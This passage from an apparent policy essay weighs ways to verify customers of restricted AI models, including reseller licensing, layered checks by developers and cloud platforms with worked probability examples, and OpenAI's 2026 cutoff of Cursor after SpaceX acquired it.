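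The best-supported objection to licensing is that the government may not be able to supervise it well. Egan and Heim expected officials to know less than the companies they supervised, and warned of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. They suggested a new unit in the Commerce Department, outside experts, spot checks and rewards for whistleblowers. In finance, companies spend far more on compliance than the government spends on enforcement. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the US agency that enforces the financial rules, had $229 million in the 2024 federal budget, including money for 350 staff. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022, nearly 180 times as much. Most of the cost of a licensing system would therefore probably fall on the licensed companies, and it would be a heavier burden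 for Kestrup than for Microsoft.

The US government may already have tried approving customers directly. According to okhodjaev in *The Access List*, a personal newsletter that draws on press reports, it approved access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 customer by customer in late June 2026. About 20 organisations could use the models from 26 June until the general release on 9 July. The account is second-hand, but if it is right, it supports licensing sellers over approving their customers, because an agency can review 20 organisations in a fortnight but couldn't review everyone on Amazon Bedrock in that time.

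A government might also start with registration alone. A company would have to identify itself and describe its checks, but it could resell without waiting for approval. Small resellers could afford this, and developers would at least know which ones had registered. Registration wouldn't stop a seller abroad who opens thousands of accounts under false names, because that seller never asks a developer for permission to resell.

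The table compares the five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who has the information? | Who can act? | Who bears the cost? | Who profits from a lax check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer verifies everyone | Developer, once customers apply | Developer where it runs the model; otherwise the platform | Developer, and customers who repeat the check for each developer | Developer, through extra sales |
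| Closest company verifies | That company | That company, for its own accounts | Resellers, especially small ones | Reseller |
| Platform verifies, developer stays liable | Platform | Platform | Platform for the check, developer for failures | Platform, unless its contract makes it pay |
| Developer approves restricted tiers only | Developer for those tiers; the seller for the rest | Developer and platform together | Mainly specialist customers | Developer, if it restricts too little |
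| Regulator licenses intermediaries | Intermediary, with inspections | Regulator and the intermediary's suppliers | Intermediaries and taxpayers | Unlicensed sellers and badly inspected ones |

### What two checks catch

Requiring two companies to agree sounds safer than relying on one, and an invented example shows how much safer. Suppose 1,000 ineligible people apply for a restricted model. Anthropic's check catches 90% of them and AWS's catches 60%. If AWS decides alone, 400 get in. If both must approve and the checks are independent, AWS catches 60% of the 100 people Anthropic missed, and 40 get in:

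(1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.04, or 4%

Independence means that an applicant who has fooled Anthropic is no more likely than any other to fool AWS. The checks are probably not independent if both companies look at the same passport scan and the same company register. Suppose 80 of the 1,000 applicants have each bought a real company with a clean record, and both checks accept them. Among the other 920, Anthropic passes 20 and AWS passes 320, so Anthropic still stops 90% of all applicants and AWS 60%. If the checks are independent for these 920, about 7 pass both (20 × 320 ÷ 920). In total, about 87 applicants get in, more than twice the 40 who would if the checks were independent for all 1,000.

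In the worst case, everyone who fools Anthropic also fools AWS. Then 100 get in and AWS's check achieves nothing.

Two checks can also do better than 4% if each company looks at what the other can't see. AWS might be poor at spotting forged documents but good at noticing that a supposedly established firm opened its account yesterday. If AWS caught 90 of the 100 people Anthropic missed, only 10 would get in. AWS would therefore add more by comparing the application with its own payment records than by asking for the passport again.

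Careful checks by Anthropic and AWS help much less if applicants can go elsewhere. Suppose a reseller offers the same model but catches only 20% of ineligible applicants. If 250 of the 1,000 ineligible applicants go there, 200 get in. The other 750 face both careful checks, and 30 of them get in, for a total of 230. Raising the share Anthropic catches from 90% to 99% would reduce the total only to 203, while raising the reseller's share from 20% to 40% would reduce it to 180. If all 1,000 instead tried Anthropic and AWS first, and the 960 who were rejected then applied to the reseller, 768 of them would get in, so the careful checks would only have delayed most of them.

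The second check also turns away more honest applicants. Suppose 10,000 of them apply, Anthropic wrongly rejects 5%, and AWS wrongly rejects 2% of the rest. Together they turn away 690, compared with 200 if AWS decided alone at the same 2% rate. The second check therefore keeps out 360 more ineligible people and 490 more honest ones. That would not be worthwhile for a customer-service chatbot, but it probably would be for a model that can break into a hospital's network.

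### Customer lists and commercial power

Every arrangement that gives the developer more information also gives it a commercial advantage. Cloud platforms, like Kestrup, have reason to worry about losing customers to the developer. If Anthropic verified everyone who uses Claude on Google Cloud, it would learn the names of a competitor's customers. Leaving the checks to Google doesn't remove the problem, because Google already sees which of its customers pay for Claude instead of Gemini.

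Heim and colleagues expected their proposal to have little effect on competition because it covered only customers with workloads costing tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. That reasoning doesn't apply to hosted models, where the list would include thousands of firms as small as Pellworth.

Egan and Heim suggested that companies compare their lists using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals only the names on both lists. Anthropic and AWS could use it to learn that they had both banned the same firm. US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors, so Egan and Heim wanted the government to publish guidance. They were somewhat encouraged by an earlier statement from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that well-designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

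Hiding the names wouldn't take away a developer's power to refuse supply. OpenAI used that power on 28 August 2026, when it told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, the AI programming application. SpaceX had just bought Cursor's parent company for $60 billion in stock, as Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters. SpaceX also owns xAI, which develops the Grok models and competes with OpenAI.

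OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed a shutoff date of 12 November and said Cursor would get no future models. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service. According to OpenAI, Twitter broke a contract with it after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also cited its responsibility for how people would use Astra, its next model. It didn't accuse Cursor itself of misuse in the notice.

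OpenAI could act because its custom agreement with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of control. Ordinary customers' terms don't appear to include such a clause, which is why a fund could buy Pellworth without any developer noticing. A developer would learn of a $60 billion sale from the news, but for a firm with 25 employees, the clause would have to come with a duty to report the sale.

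The decision also suited OpenAI commercially, because its coding tool, Codex, competes with Cursor. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) concluded that the withdrawal strengthens Codex and turns model access into "a competitive instrument". Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*.

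The details fit both explanations. Cursor's users could keep using OpenAI's models with their own OpenAI key, or through Azure or Bedrock, according to a TipRanks report cited by International Business Times. So OpenAI wasn't trying to exclude the end customers. Users with their own keys would deal directly with OpenAI, which could verify and suspend them individually. That is better for safety, and it also moves customers from a competitor's account to OpenAI's. But their requests would presumably still pass through Cursor's software, so the change wouldn't fully keep SpaceX from seeing the models' output.

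Truell said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, so Cursor could probably manage without them. Pellworth's web tool depends on one developer's model, so a similar notice could shut it down.

Some protections would limit this power without reducing safety much. A developer could publish its criteria, give reasons for a refusal and let an independent body hear appeals. It could also hire an outside company to verify customers and report only whether each one qualifies, which would keep the names from its sales staff. A legal duty to supply everyone who meets the criteria would go further, but the criteria would then have to cover whether a customer can be trusted as well as who it is. SpaceX would pass any identity check, but OpenAI objected because it expected SpaceX to break the rules.
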